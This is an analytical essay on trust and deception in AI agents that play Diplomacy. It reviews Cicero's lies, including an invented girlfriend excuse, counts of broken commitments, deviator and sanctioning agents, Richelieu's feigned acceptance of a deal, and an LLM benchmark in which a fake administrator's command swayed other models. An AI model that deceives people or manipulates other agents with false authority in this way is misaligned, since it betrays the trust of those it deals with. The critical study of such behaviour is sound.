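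The line "England thinks I'm supporting him" raises the same issue. It correctly describes another player's belief, but the intent behind the message to Germany contained only French and German orders, so the statement about England must have come from the language model. The planner didn't request it or use it as a record of what England believed.

Cicero's excuse about a girlfriend has even less to do with planning. The *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* list invented details about personal life as a known fault of the language model. People in the training games often chat about their lives, earlier games or problems with the website, and the model learned to do the same without any facts to draw on. Its input included the number of seconds since the last message, so it could have produced an excuse that suited a long gap, but the input didn't include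 the server failure.

The team tried to reduce such inventions by blocking about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone", "previous game" and "internet", which it collected from games that Cicero played against itself. Players in those games would have had little reason to ask where another player had been for ten minutes. That may be why the list didn't prevent this answer, if the list was already in use.

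Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by making the other player trust it as a human. That is possible, but the evidence doesn't show that the program selected the message for this effect. Cicero's developers also had an interest in players believing it was human, because they had kept its presence in the league secret partly to find out how well it could pass as one.

### Counting broken commitments

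A few striking cases can't show how often Cicero broke its promises, or whether it did so more than people do. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* provides the only counts of broken promises discussed here. In its 24 games, people filled 69 seats and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. The people were recruits from Diplomacy forums who earned at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each turn included ten minutes of negotiation, twice as long as in Cicero's league.

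The researchers counted a broken commitment whenever a player said it would make a move, or agreed to one that another player proposed, and then left that move out of its final orders. The count includes lies, changes of plan and mistakes. A program extracted the promised moves from the messages and compared them with the orders.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments found | Share of messages |
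|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to another copy | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |
| A person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| A person to another person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

The researchers conclude that people are more deceptive than Cicero, but the program that found the broken commitments was unreliable. In a sample of 4,792 messages, it flagged 39, and experts agreed with only 20 of them, a precision of 0.51. It also missed 8 that the experts had found. If it makes the same errors with every sender, all the true rates are about 28% lower than those in the table and the comparison between people and Cicero stays the same. But if it wrongly flags people's messages more often than Cicero's, for example because of their casual phrasing, part of the gap is measurement error.

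Dividing by messages also favors Cicero, because Cicero writes more. The 53 commitments that Cicero broke to people and the 63 that people broke to Cicero come from the same pairs of players. With counts this small, chance could easily produce a difference of ten. Across all recipients, a copy of Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments per game and a person about 1.4. Dividing by the number of promises would be fairer than either method, but the study doesn't give that number.

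The program also detected only specific moves and checked back only one message in the conversation, so it couldn't detect a broken alliance, for example. It missed an exchange in which France and Germany agreed to demilitarize their border and Germany then moved into the Ruhr. It would probably also have missed the cases that Park and colleagues found: the conditional offer to defend England, the demilitarized zone and the non-aggression agreement. Cicero's intents are also worst at expressing these kinds of promise. The study therefore measured Cicero's reliability on promises of particular moves, which its design protects best.

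### People who change their minds

Another result from the study bears on the team's defense. The players marked each message they sent as truthful, a lie or neutral. Experts then read 1,611 of these messages from four games and judged 16 to be lies, only 3 of which the senders had marked as lies.

One of the other 13 came from a person playing France. Germany asked to keep Burgundy clear, and France agreed, marked the answer as truthful, and then moved into Burgundy. The researchers believe that players like this one were honest when they wrote and later decided to break their word. Some may have carelessly marked a lie as truthful. Changing one's mind after a sincere promise therefore plausibly describes much human play too, and the team didn't invent the category to excuse Cicero.

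Conversely, the senders marked 75 of the 1,611 messages as lies, and the experts agreed on only 3 of them. People often lied about relationships, for example by welcoming an alliance they didn't want, and such a lie may never conflict with a particular order.

### Lies to a program

People marked 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 of 5,151), compared with 2.0% of their messages to each other (45 of 2,276), so they lied to Cicero about 2.7 times as often. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* divides both counts of lies by all 7,395 messages that people sent and gets 3.7% and 0.6%. Those figures make it look as if people lied to Cicero six times as often, because people sent Cicero more than twice as many messages as they sent each other. (The message totals for the two kinds of recipient add up to slightly more than 7,395, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.)

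The researchers think players expected few consequences for lying to Cicero because they believed it doesn't hold grudges. This is a guess, and another possible reason is that many people feel less guilty about lying to an opponent they have recognized as a program. The players' belief about grudges is close to the truth for Cicero's planner, which keeps no record of who has lied to it beyond the messages themselves.

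People were also more likely to mark messages from Cicero as lies (14.4%, or 1,005 of 6,960) than messages from other people (7.1%, or 162 of 2,276). In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, and 17% said the same of the AI players.

These suspicions are poor evidence of actual lies. Among messages between people, recipients correctly identified 5 of the 45 lies. Marking 7.1% of messages at random would have caught about 3. In another sample, people marked 289 of the 1,868 messages they received as lies, and experts agreed with 5 of those judgments. Players may have distrusted Cicero because they recognized it as a program, or because its plans changed several times in a turn and its messages changed with them.

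### Did the deception win games?

Park and colleagues write that repeated deception helped Cicero to an overwhelming victory in the North Sea game, where it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. We can't check this because we don't know how that game would have gone if Cicero hadn't deceived anyone, but other results suggest that its messages generally had little to do with its victories.

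Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games with people, but they held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance. Their advantage in supply centers varied greatly by country. Cicero averaged 7.9 centers as Austria, where people averaged 1.0, but only 4.1 as Italy, where people averaged 3.9.

In the 180 games that Cicero played against itself, discussing moves made almost no difference to how many supply centers it held. People followed Cicero's suggestions only about half as often as one another's. Copies of Cicero were harder to persuade than people, following 8.6% of suggestions from people and 7.0% of those from other copies.

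None of these figures measures whether a promise kept its victim from defending against an attack, which is the effect that matters most for a betrayal. The study counts persuasion only when a player adopts a move that someone suggested. If England believes a promise and leaves its coast unguarded, as it had already planned to do, the promise has protected Cicero's attack but doesn't count as persuasion. The games between copies of Cicero can't show how well this works on people either. Each copy predicts other players with piKL, which discounts a promise when breaking it would benefit the player who made it, and people may be more trusting.

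## Diplomacy programs that keep track of trust

Cicero's planner has no variable for trust. Other Diplomacy programs store a judgment of each opponent and use it directly when they choose their moves.

Diplomacy programs kept track of trust before Cicero. The Bordeaux Diplomat, a program from the 1990s, kept a matrix of social relations to work out which opponents were likely to betray it. *DipBlue* (2015), by Ferreira, Lopes Cardoso and Reis, describes this program and introduces a new one that tracks trust with a single number for each opponent.

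### DipBlue's trust ratio

DipBlue negotiates in a formal language that lets it propose peace, propose an alliance against a named enemy or ask for a particular order. It keeps a trust ratio for each opponent, which starts at 1. The ratio falls when the opponent attacks or breaks an agreement, and rises when the opponent keeps an agreement or is nearby and doesn't attack. The same event changes a high ratio more than a low one, so an attack by an ally lowers trust more than the same attack by an enemy.

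The program also calculates "friction", which is 1 divided by trust, and ends its peace with any opponent whose friction passes a threshold. Trust also affects the choice of orders. DipBlue rates each possible order by combining the scores of several modules, one of which scales the value of an attack according to DipBlue's trust in the target. Suppose attacks on Austria and Italy are both worth 10, and DipBlue's trust is 2 for Austria and 0.5 for Italy. If the module multiplies by friction, the attack on Austria falls to 5 and the one on Italy rises to 20. (These numbers are invented.)

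Requests, by contrast, gain value as trust rises. If an ally asks for an order worth 8 when DipBlue's own choice is worth 10, DipBlue refuses at a trust of 1. At a trust of 1.5, the request counts as 12 and DipBlue accepts. An agreement also loses value if trust falls before DipBlue has carried it out, so the program sometimes breaks agreements.

Ferreira and colleagues ran 70 games for each combination of programs and compared average finishing places, where 4 is an even result. Most of the opponents were copies of DumbBot, a simple program that doesn't negotiate. Against six DumbBots, a version of DipBlue without negotiation or trust averaged 4.3. The full DipBlue did worse, averaging 4.63. It had nobody to negotiate with but still adjusted its trust after attacks. The researchers suggest that its falling trust ratios made it more aggressive toward its neighbors. They also found that programs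 did better when their enemies were far away.

The drop could also be chance. If a program were equally likely to finish in any of the seven places, the difference between two 70-game averages would have a standard error of about 0.34, and the observed difference is 0.33.

Tracking trust looked more useful when DipBlue had a partner. When paired with a program that obeys every feasible request, DipBlue finished higher than "Naive", a version that negotiates but doesn't notice broken agreements. DipBlue did best when paired with Naive, which it could betray without consequences. It did less well with a second DipBlue, which could detect betrayals. The researchers count this as support for reasoning about trust, but it is more direct evidence that betrayal helps against a partner that doesn't notice it.

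### Agents that sign, break and punish

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea on a much larger scale. They let pairs of programs that already played no-press Diplomacy sign contracts about the coming turn. A peace contract forbids each side from attacking the other's units or supply centers. A second type of contract fixes every order of both players.

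To find a good contract of the second kind, the program simulates the next turn with and without it and looks for a high value of

(d₁ − n₁) × (d₂ − n₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the two players' estimated chances of winning with the contract, and n₁ and n₂ their chances without it. A contract that adds 3 percentage points for each player scores 9, while one that adds 5 for the first and 1 for the second scores 5. The rule, known as the Nash bargaining solution, therefore favors contracts that the other side has a reason to accept.

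At first, the agents had to keep their contracts. In games against copies of themselves that couldn't sign contracts, they won up to 2.49 times as often with full contracts and up to 56% more often with peace contracts. The researchers then made the contracts non-binding, as promises are in Diplomacy, and compared several kinds of agent.

| Agent | After signing a contract | After a partner breaks one |
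|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps it | Carries on as before |
| Simple Deviator | Chooses its orders as if it had signed nothing | Carries on as before |
| Conditional Deviator | Breaks it whenever that seems worth more | Carries on as before |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps it | Signs nothing more with the breaker |
| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps it | Tries to lower the breaker's chance of winning |

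The Conditional Deviator chooses the action that would gain it the most if its partner kept the contract. Cicero can arrive at a betrayal in a similar way, but its anchor policy slightly penalizes breaking its word, a penalty the Conditional Deviator lacks. Against Baseline Negotiators, Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often.

The Sanctioning Agent responds to a breach by changing what it maximizes. Normally, it picks the action with the highest estimated chance of winning for itself. Once a partner has broken a contract with it, it picks the action that maximizes

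V(own) − α × V(breaker)

until the end of the game. V(own) and V(breaker) are the two players' estimated chances of winning after the turn, and α sets how much the breaker's losses matter. The researchers used α = 1, so the agent will give up one point of its own chances to take more than one point from the breaker.

Suppose a Sanctioning Agent plays France, and England has just broken a contract with it. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that attacking Italy would give France a 20% chance of winning and England 15%, while attacking England would give France 17% and England 8%. Before the breach, France would have attacked Italy. Now it subtracts England's chance from its own, so attacking Italy scores 20 − 15 = 5 and attacking England scores 17 − 8 = 9. France therefore attacks England, even though this lowers its own chance of winning by three percentage points.

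The sanctioning rule describes the kind of vindictive player that Cicero's player types leave out, but it includes no state of anger. The agent records only whether each opponent has broken a contract with it. A breach changes the formula the agent uses to rank actions, and therefore its policy. The value of α is the same for trivial and ruinous breaches and doesn't decrease over the following turns, and the contracts offer no way to apologize. Kramár and colleagues write that Binary Negotiators cease to trust a deviator, but they mark the phrase as colloquial.

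Punishment removed most of the reward for breaking contracts. Binary Negotiators either beat Conditional Deviators or greatly reduced their lead. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered the deviators, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent.

The researchers then tuned a deviator to beat six Sanctioning Agents. This "Learned Deviator" keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from a breach is above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. It treats retaliation as a small danger if its strongest contract partner is weak, or if that partner is so dominant that the partner already has every reason to hold the deviator back.

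With the best thresholds, the Learned Deviator kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of its full contracts. In the few games where it broke a peace contract, it did so on turn 82 of about 101 on average, and it won 53.1% of those games. Across all games, it won 1.7% more often than a Sanctioning Agent with peace contracts and 1.0% more often with full contracts. If every game had a winner, a ratio based on 40,000 games would have a standard error of about 1.4%, so these advantages may be luck. Kramár and colleagues point out that people also sometimes keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game. The Learned Deviator's rare betrayals fit Markus Zijlstra's explanation, in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, that lies have to be rare to work.

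Punishing a player who breaks a contract also hurts the punisher. If many players break contracts, the harm adds up, and agents that could learn might stop punishing. Kramár and colleagues therefore describe a population of Sanctioning Agents as only close to an equilibrium.

### Notes in words

A formal contract lists the permitted orders, so an agent can check with certainty whether its partner broke it. In ordinary conversation, a player has to judge what someone promised and whether they meant it, and newer programs use a large language model to make these judgments.

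*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes such a player, which was not trained on human Diplomacy games. At the start of each turn, the program prompts a language model to identify what the other countries intend, which of them to weaken and which would make a suitable ally. It includes the answers in its next prompt, which has the model set a sub-goal for the turn. During negotiation, the model works through a fixed series of questions, including whether the other player is lying and whether to change the relationship.

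Richelieu also keeps a credibility score for each player. After each turn, it compares the player's statements with their orders, marks the statements as true or false, and updates the score. The score is one of three main influences on whether the program accepts a new statement. The other two are whether the statement fits the goals the program has already inferred for the player, which matters most, and similar situations from its memory.

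In a published example, Richelieu played Germany, and England proposed a truce and a joint attack on France. Richelieu judged that England would probably attack once German units had left. It pretended to accept, told France that it wanted peace and kept its units in Belgium, where England's attack then failed. Cicero was similarly cautious about giving up Kiel and Holland, but Richelieu expresses its suspicion in words.

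Guan and colleagues tested Richelieu against Cicero in games with conversation. In games with four Richelieus and three Ciceros, the average win rate per seat was 6.83% for Richelieu and 6.03% for Cicero. With three Richelieus and four Ciceros, the rates were 6.70% and 6.10%. If they played their usual 1,000 games per arrangement, each gap is at most a little more than one standard error. In games without an outright winner, Richelieu also finished with the most centers more often than Cicero.

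The researchers started from the bare language model and added the program's other parts one at a time to see what each contributed. Three copies of each version played against four Ciceros. A player counted as "defeated" if it lost all its centers or another player won outright.

| Version of the program | Wins | Defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| Adding relationships and intentions of others | 0.7% | 87.5% |
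| Adding sub-goals | 3.3% | 65.3% |
| Adding the negotiation steps | 3.8% | 57.3% |
| Adding reflection on past situations | 5.2% | 48.7% |
| Adding experience from games against itself | 6.7% | 44.4% |

On their own, the notes on relationships and intentions helped the program survive but hardly helped it win. Sub-goals made a much bigger difference, but the planner chooses them using the list of allies and enemies, so part of that gain may depend on the notes. The table doesn't include a test of the complete program without the notes, which would separate the two effects. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the credibility score either.

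Changing Richelieu's language model shifted its win rate by more than its lead over Cicero. With the same design and the same kind of practice against itself, Richelieu's win rate was about 0.7 percentage points above Cicero's when it used GPT-4, roughly equal when it used Llama 3, and 1.6 points below when it used ERNIE Bot. Before that practice, the GPT-4 version was 1.5 points behind Cicero. We therefore can't use a comparison between Richelieu and Cicero to measure how much written relationships help, since the two programs differ in nearly everything else as well.

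Guan and colleagues also checked whether the notes were accurate in games between versions of Richelieu that used different language models. The GPT-4 version identified relationships correctly 85.74% of the time and intentions 74.67% of the time, and the Llama 3 version did almost as well. But all the players ran the same procedure, so their relationships and intentions were probably easier to identify than people's would be.

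### Five labels and a diary

The software by Duffy and colleagues gives each language model a private diary and a label for its relationship with every other power: enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or ally. The model updates the labels after each round of negotiation and receives them as part of the game description when it chooses orders. For analysis, the researchers convert the labels to numbers from −2 to 2.

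The labels may partly repeat what is already visible on the board. Every model except Claude Opus 4 rated its relationships with the other powers much lower as it gained supply centers. Negotiation can also change the labels. In one experiment, all the other powers, controlled by the small model Mistral-Small, began by labeling Turkey an enemy. The researchers told the model playing Turkey to win them over in a single round of negotiation, using a prescribed method. Counting any improvement in the label as success, a fake administrator's command succeeded in 31% of attempts and lies in 11%. Sincere apologies and lies worked better than reasoned arguments or appeals to fairness and empathy.

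Russia's false thanks exploited a similar weakness in Cicero's action model. A DipBlue opponent can't raise its trust ratio just by apologizing. The experiment recorded only the changes in the labels, so it doesn't show whether Turkey's neighbors became less likely to attack.

In the main benchmark, each model played 20 games against copies of the small model Devstral-Small. The two strongest models, o3 and Kimi-K2, differed by only 0.65 points (p = 0.79), although the other players rated their relationships with o3 much more warmly. Without any conversation, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2 (p = 0.021). Duffy and colleagues had suspected that good relationships hold a player back by making it reluctant to take territory from its allies, and they considered the result consistent with this. But removing conversation takes away all the messages between players, so the comparison can't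 isolate the effect of the relationship labels.

The researchers also had two copies of GPT-4o identify the promises that four models made as France and check whether France kept them in its next orders. The average rate of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. The models broke promises of support most often, 66% to 76% of the time. Duffy and colleagues think this shows a grasp of strategy, since the models mostly kept promises that required little sacrifice, such as staying neutral. But the models may also have broken promises by mistake, because general-purpose models often got support orders wrong. If so, a player that lowered its trust after every broken promise would often be punishing mistakes.

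Duffy and colleagues tested removing one kind of record, the history of past orders, from the prompt for choosing new orders. Devstral-Small's orders succeeded more often without it. The model had tended to copy what players had done before. A player needs the old orders to see who kept a promise, but the extra text may do a small model more harm than good. The test measured whether individual orders worked and didn't cover the relationship labels.

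### Judging the offer

A program can also look for deception in an offer without keeping a record of the player who made it. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes CTRL-D, which uses a value function to estimate three signs of deception in a proposal, called bait, switch and edge. The names suggest that these measure how attractive the offer looks, what happens if the sender does something else, and what the sender gains from that.

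In the earlier example with invented numbers, England offers to leave the Channel. Accepting looks 6 points better for France than staying on the coast, but is 6 points worse if the offer is false. England gains 1 point by attacking, so it has a small reason to lie. These estimates come from comparing what would happen under different orders, without considering England's past honesty.

This is close to how piKL corrects a promise, except that CTRL-D predicts whether the proposal is deceptive, which Cicero never does explicitly. Its flags were usually right, but it missed many lies. The language model it was compared with caught more lies but was less precise. CTRL-D first has to translate a message into a logical form, which sometimes fails, and it can judge only proposals that name specific actions, so it would miss a false declaration of friendship. The researchers evaluated it on recorded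 messages. They suggest that it could prompt people to pause over a suspicious offer, but they haven't tested this in live games.

### Do the records improve play?

Kramár and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that keeping a record of breaches helps. Their agents used the same underlying networks and differed mainly in how they treated contracts and breaches, so a better language model can't explain the differences in their results. Remembering breaches and acting on them protected the agents from players who regularly broke contracts. When nobody broke a contract, Sanctioning Agents played exactly like Baseline Negotiators. These results support a conclusion only about formal contracts between programs.

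The evidence doesn't settle whether tracking trust helps programs that negotiate in words. A fair test would run the same language model against the same opponents with and without its relationship notes. Duffy and colleagues can replay a single phase of a game 120 times for less than $10, but the benefits of a reputation build up over many turns, so the test would need complete games.

A test of whether tracking trust helps would also need human opponents, because in the experiments described here, all of these programs played against other programs. Cicero has no trust variable and still outscored people in its league, so a program can play well without one, at least in short games against strangers. But people lied to Cicero more often than to each other, perhaps because they believed it held no grudges. If that is the reason, people might lie less to a program that visibly remembered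 betrayals, a benefit that games between programs can't reveal.

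## Whether predicted moves can stand in for trust and resentment

Games between programs haven't settled whether a player that negotiates in words does better if it keeps a record of trust. There is also an argument that it could never need one, provided it predicts behavior well enough:

1. To choose well, a planner needs only the probabilities of what the other players will do, given what it does itself.
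2. An ally's attitude affects the game only through the ally's moves and messages.
3. A complete distribution over future moves and messages therefore leaves out nothing that matters for play.

The first premise follows from the definition of expected score. Let s be a strategy, meaning a rule for what the planner will order and write in every situation that might come up. Its value is

EV(s) = Σ P(h | s) × score(h)

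The sum runs over every course h that the rest of the game could take, including all orders and messages, and score(h) is the planner's final score under h. The formula has no term for anyone's state of mind, but P(h | s) must describe the effects of the planner's behavior, not just what usually accompanies it. Cicero's action model failed to do this when Russia thanked England for an agreement that didn't exist.

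The premise also depends on the planner caring only about its score. Someone playing with friends might give up a center to avoid hurting one of them, and would want to know whether the friend was hurt even if the friend never showed it. Cicero has no such concern, so the premise holds for it.

The second premise looks safe too, at least for online games. Players on webDiplomacy can affect each other only through their orders, their messages, the timing of those messages and their votes for a draw, so a grudge that a player never acts on or mentions makes no difference to the score. In a face-to-face game, a raised eyebrow could matter as well, and we could add it to the list of behaviors to predict. Bakhtin and colleagues report that in their earlier experiments without conversation, several players said they had tried to identify the program among their opponents so that they could attack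 it. The board doesn't show a dislike of programs, but that dislike would have affected the game through their attacks.

Even if a complete distribution over a player's actions leaves out nothing that matters for play, it may be impossible to compute without representing attitudes such as trust and resentment. A player with five units has about 140 trillion possible sequences of actions over two turns, not counting messages. No program can list a probability for each one, so it has to generate the probabilities from something smaller, which might include a compact description of who trusts whom.

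Cicero's planner computes only a small part of P(h | s), the distribution over the current turn's orders, and relies on the value function for the rest. Cicero's success therefore can't show what a complete distribution could do.

### Two identical boards

Suppose Cicero is playing France in two games, both in spring 1904. The units, supply centers and previous turn's orders are the same in each. In the first game, France and England have left each other alone since 1901. In the second, France promised in spring 1902 to stay out of the English Channel, then moved in and later withdrew. In both games, England has just agreed to take its own fleet out of the Channel.

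England will probably be less reliable in the second game. Suppose people in England's position leave the Channel 80% of the time in the first game and 40% in the second. With the payoffs from the earlier Channel example, turning inland is worth 17.6% in the first game and 12.8% in the second. Staying on the coast is worth 14%, so France should turn inland only in the first.

The betrayal can affect Cicero's choice only if some part of the program receives information about it.

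| Part of Cicero | Input | Can it differ between the two games? |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | Current board, previous board, last orders | No |
| Network that fills in the other five players' orders | The same, plus the two orders under consideration | No |
| Player types | Six fixed values, scaled to the position | No |
| Action model | Board, orders back to the previous movement turn, conversation | Only through the conversation |
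| Language model | The same, plus the intent | Through the conversation, or through an intent that the conversation has changed |

By spring 1903, none of these inputs still included the orders that broke the promise. The action model's order history goes back only to the previous movement turn, so it no longer contained the move into the Channel.

If England never mentioned the betrayal and has written the same messages in both games, Cicero's inputs are identical, so it must give England the same probabilities in both, however well its networks have learned from human play. If one such position in ten follows a betrayal, the best single prediction is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. (This leaves aside piKL's adjustment, which is also the same in both games.) At 76%, Cicero values turning inland at 17.1%, so it turns inland in both games. In the second game, it loses 1.2 percentage points on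 average by doing so.

The result may be different if England complained in fall 1902. The action model takes up to 2,048 tokens of text, and if the text is too long, older messages are the most likely to be cut. In the sample input that Bakhtin and colleagues published, the conversation begins partway through the previous turn. Cicero exchanged about 18 messages per turn in the league, or about three with each player. If each message takes 30 tokens and the board and orders take 600, about 48 messages fit. Three turns of conversation with England alone come to about nine messages, so the complaint would still be in the input when Cicero predicts England's orders. Three turns with all six players come to about 55, so the complaint would probably be missing when the language model writes to England. Cicero could then predict wary orders from England but write to it as if it had never complained.

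Even when the complaint is in the input, the action model must have learned that a complaint from two years earlier makes people less likely to cooperate. If it has, the anchor probability of withdrawal would be lower, and Cicero might stay on the coast. But the value function would still miss any later loss caused by England waiting for a chance to retaliate.

The example is a problem for Cicero but not for the general argument. A complete distribution depends on the whole history of the game, so it would give 80% in one case and 40% in the other. Cicero lacks information about the past, and a list of old orders would supply some of it without naming any attitude.

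### A hidden variable that works like trust

Predicting several turns ahead is harder, because a player's behavior in one turn is evidence about its behavior in the next. Suppose England is equally likely to trust France or to be wary of it. England keeps an agreement 90% of the time if it trusts France and 30% of the time if it is wary. France can't observe whether England trusts it, but it can update its estimate from what England does.

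| What England has done so far | Chance that England trusts France | Chance that it keeps the next agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 60% |
| Kept one agreement | 75% | 75% |
| Kept two | 90% | 84% |
| Kept one, then broke one | 30% | 48% |
| Broke one | 12.5% | 37.5% |

A planner that ignored this history would predict 60% every time, and would put the chance of three kept agreements in a row at 0.6³, or 21.6%. The correct figure is 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.84, or 37.8%. To get long-term predictions right, the planner needs a variable that carries over from turn to turn, like the one in the middle column. If a French betrayal could also turn England from trusting to wary, that variable would respond to France's conduct as well.

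Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. They would see something like an attitude in England's hidden condition, which has typical causes (kept and broken promises) and typical effects (cooperation or caution). If trust is the state that plays this role, a planner that tracks the condition is tracking England's trust, even if its programmers call it something else.

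Defenders of the sufficiency argument can reply that the trust variable is only a way to keep track of predictions. In this example, the two percentage columns contain the same information. If p is the chance that England keeps its next agreement, the chance that it trusts France is (p − 0.3) / 0.6, so a program could store only p. With more possible conditions, it would have to store more predictions, such as what England would do if France asked for support or apologized, but a similar conversion often works.

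I think this reply shows that a planner doesn't need a variable labeled "trust", but not that the planner represents no attitude. If the stored predictions rise and fall with England's trust, and the planner uses them wherever that trust matters, a functionalist can say that the predictions represent it in another form. The two sides then agree about what the program has to compute but disagree about how to describe it.

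A number for how far England trusts France represents someone else's attitude, much as an entry in a notebook would. DipBlue's trust ratio, by contrast, changes how DipBlue itself treats an opponent, so it might count as an attitude of DipBlue's own, though a very thin one. Most functionalists would also expect trust to respond to excuses and to connect with beliefs about the other player's motives, and the ratio does neither.

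Cicero's planner has no variable for trust or resentment. Its action model might have formed one while learning to predict orders, and researchers could check because Meta AI has published Cicero's code. They could add a complaint from two game years earlier to one copy of a game's conversation and compare the orders the model predicts for each copy. They could then look for a single internal quantity that changes in the same way after a complaint, a refusal and a cold reply, and that affects several different predictions. Neither the Cicero paper nor its supplement reports a test like this.

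### Trust and reliance

Some philosophers would say that even a perfect estimate of whether England will keep its word falls short of trust. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trusting someone from merely relying on them. For example, Immanuel Kant's neighbors could set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. Baier thinks trust is reliance on another person's good will, which is why its failure can amount to betrayal.

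Richard Holton (1994), in *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe*, argues that relying on someone's good will isn't enough for trust, since a confidence trickster relies on his victims' good will without trusting them. For Holton, trusting someone means relying on them and being ready to feel betrayed if they fail you, or grateful if they don't. Katherine Hawley (2014), in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment*, instead holds that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they are committed to doing it and to rely on them to meet that commitment.

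Cicero relies on other players in the sense that it leaves its coast open when it predicts that England will withdraw. But at least in its planner, it has no readiness to feel betrayed, and if England attacks, the planner calculates its next move from a worse position. When Cicero's own reassurances make England more likely to withdraw and an attack on England more profitable, Cicero is close to Holton's trickster.

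Reliance seems to be enough for choosing moves. If France thinks there is an 85% chance that England will leave the Channel, that estimate justifies the same risk whether France trusts England or only relies on it, as one relies on a clock.

The distinction between predicting a move and trusting a player matters more when the program has to predict people who do trust. Suppose that in one game the English fleet has stayed in the North Sea for three years because that suited England, and France has come to count on it. In another game, the fleet has stayed there because England promised it would. In both games, France thinks the fleet is 85% likely to stay another turn, and it leaves. The first French player has misjudged a habit, while the second, who gave the same probability, has a grievance and is more likely to demand an explanation, warn other players or retaliate even if that weakens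 France.

Peter Strawson argues in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that we resent the ill will or indifference we see in someone's conduct, so a good excuse can remove the resentment without undoing the harm. If England says it entered the wrong order, France has still lost the center but may go on cooperating. A planner that records only the loss would leave out the effect of the excuse.

These differences all show up in later moves and messages, so a complete distribution would include them. The distinction between trust and reliance therefore doesn't refute the sufficiency argument, but it does show that the distribution has to depend on what players promised and why they broke their word, as well as on what they ordered. Cicero's predictions can depend on the promises and reasons only through the text of the conversation.

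One version of the objection still stands, because someone might behave exactly like a resentful player in every possible situation without resenting anyone, as a perfect actor would. Functionalists think there would be no difference between this person and a resentful one, at least if the inner causes of their behavior matched too. Others disagree, and some think a feeling would be missing, though who is right wouldn't matter for winning at Diplomacy.

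### Prediction from the intentional stance

Daniel Dennett makes prediction the test of whether something has attitudes. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes a strategy in which we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. In his view, anything whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense.

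Cicero's planner already takes a limited version of this stance. piKL assumes that every player wants points, and the pairwise calculation is a rough substitute for what each player believes. Cicero's predictions therefore do involve attitudes, but the planner doesn't attribute attitudes toward particular players, such as England's distrust of France.

Dennett also argues that a complete table of predictions would not make attitudes superfluous. He imagines Martians who can predict every physical movement on Earth, including how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he orders 500 shares. But many other movements would have had the same effect on the market, and if the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern. In Diplomacy, England can express distrust by complaining, by answering in one word or by asking Russia for help. A table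 that listed every case separately could be correct and still not show what the cases have in common.

Someone who thinks predicted moves are enough can accept this, since a planner with complete predictions loses nothing by missing a pattern. But Cicero's networks had to learn from a limited number of games and then predict what players would do after messages that nobody had written before. To do this, a predictor has to generalize, and grouping different signs of distrust together is an efficient way to do so. Dennett's argument therefore gives a reason to expect a good practical predictor to contain something like attitudes, but it doesn't prove that Cicero does.

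On Dennett's view, whether it is right to say that England resents France depends on how much saying so helps us predict what England will do. Studies of games between people can show whether signs of attitude contain any information a planner could use.

### Evidence from human betrayals and lies

Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic harbingers of betrayal*, looked for warning signs by comparing the language of alliances that ended in betrayal with that of alliances that lasted. They collected 145,000 messages from 249 games on two online platforms, and used the players' moves to identify friendships and the attacks that ended some of them. Their published data contain 500 sequences of interaction between allies.

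In lasting friendships, the two players' messages were balanced. Sudden changes in the balance of positive sentiment, politeness or talk about future plans signaled a coming betrayal, but a classifier trained on such cues was right only about 57% of the time, a little better than chance. If such evidence raised France's estimate of English loyalty from 50% to 57%, the value of turning inland would rise from 14% to about 14.8%.

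The study shows that tone can carry information about future moves. It doesn't show how much of this information was already visible on the board, since a player who is about to attack has usually moved units into place first. The researchers inferred friendship and betrayal from the moves afterwards, so the study also has no direct evidence of what players felt or intended. A betrayer's politeness might reflect guilt, calculation or an effort to seem normal.

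The 2020 study *It Takes Two to Lie* came closer to the players' intentions by having them label their own messages as truths or lies. In its 12 games, a bot on the chat service Discord delivered each message only after the sender had labeled it. Players received at least $40 for finishing a game, and the one with the most successful lies received $10 more. The researchers kept this bonus small so that nobody would label everything a lie.

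About 5% of the messages were lies, and recipients suspected a similar number, but mostly the wrong ones. In the games reserved for testing, players caught 42 of 207 lies, or 20%. (The paper's figure of 88.3% for lies spotted by humans appears to be the share of all messages, true and false, that they judged correctly.) The reported scores imply that about a quarter of players' suspicions were right, which is better than the 8% they would have achieved by picking messages at random.

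The best computer model caught 38 of the 207 lies, using the message, the earlier conversation and the difference in supply centers between the two players. Recipients caught only 10 of those 38, so together they and the model caught 70 lies, about a third. Recipients did better when they could check a claim with a third player. The model was better at detecting lies in vague excuses, long apologies and promises of a lasting alliance, which try to influence a relationship without naming any orders.

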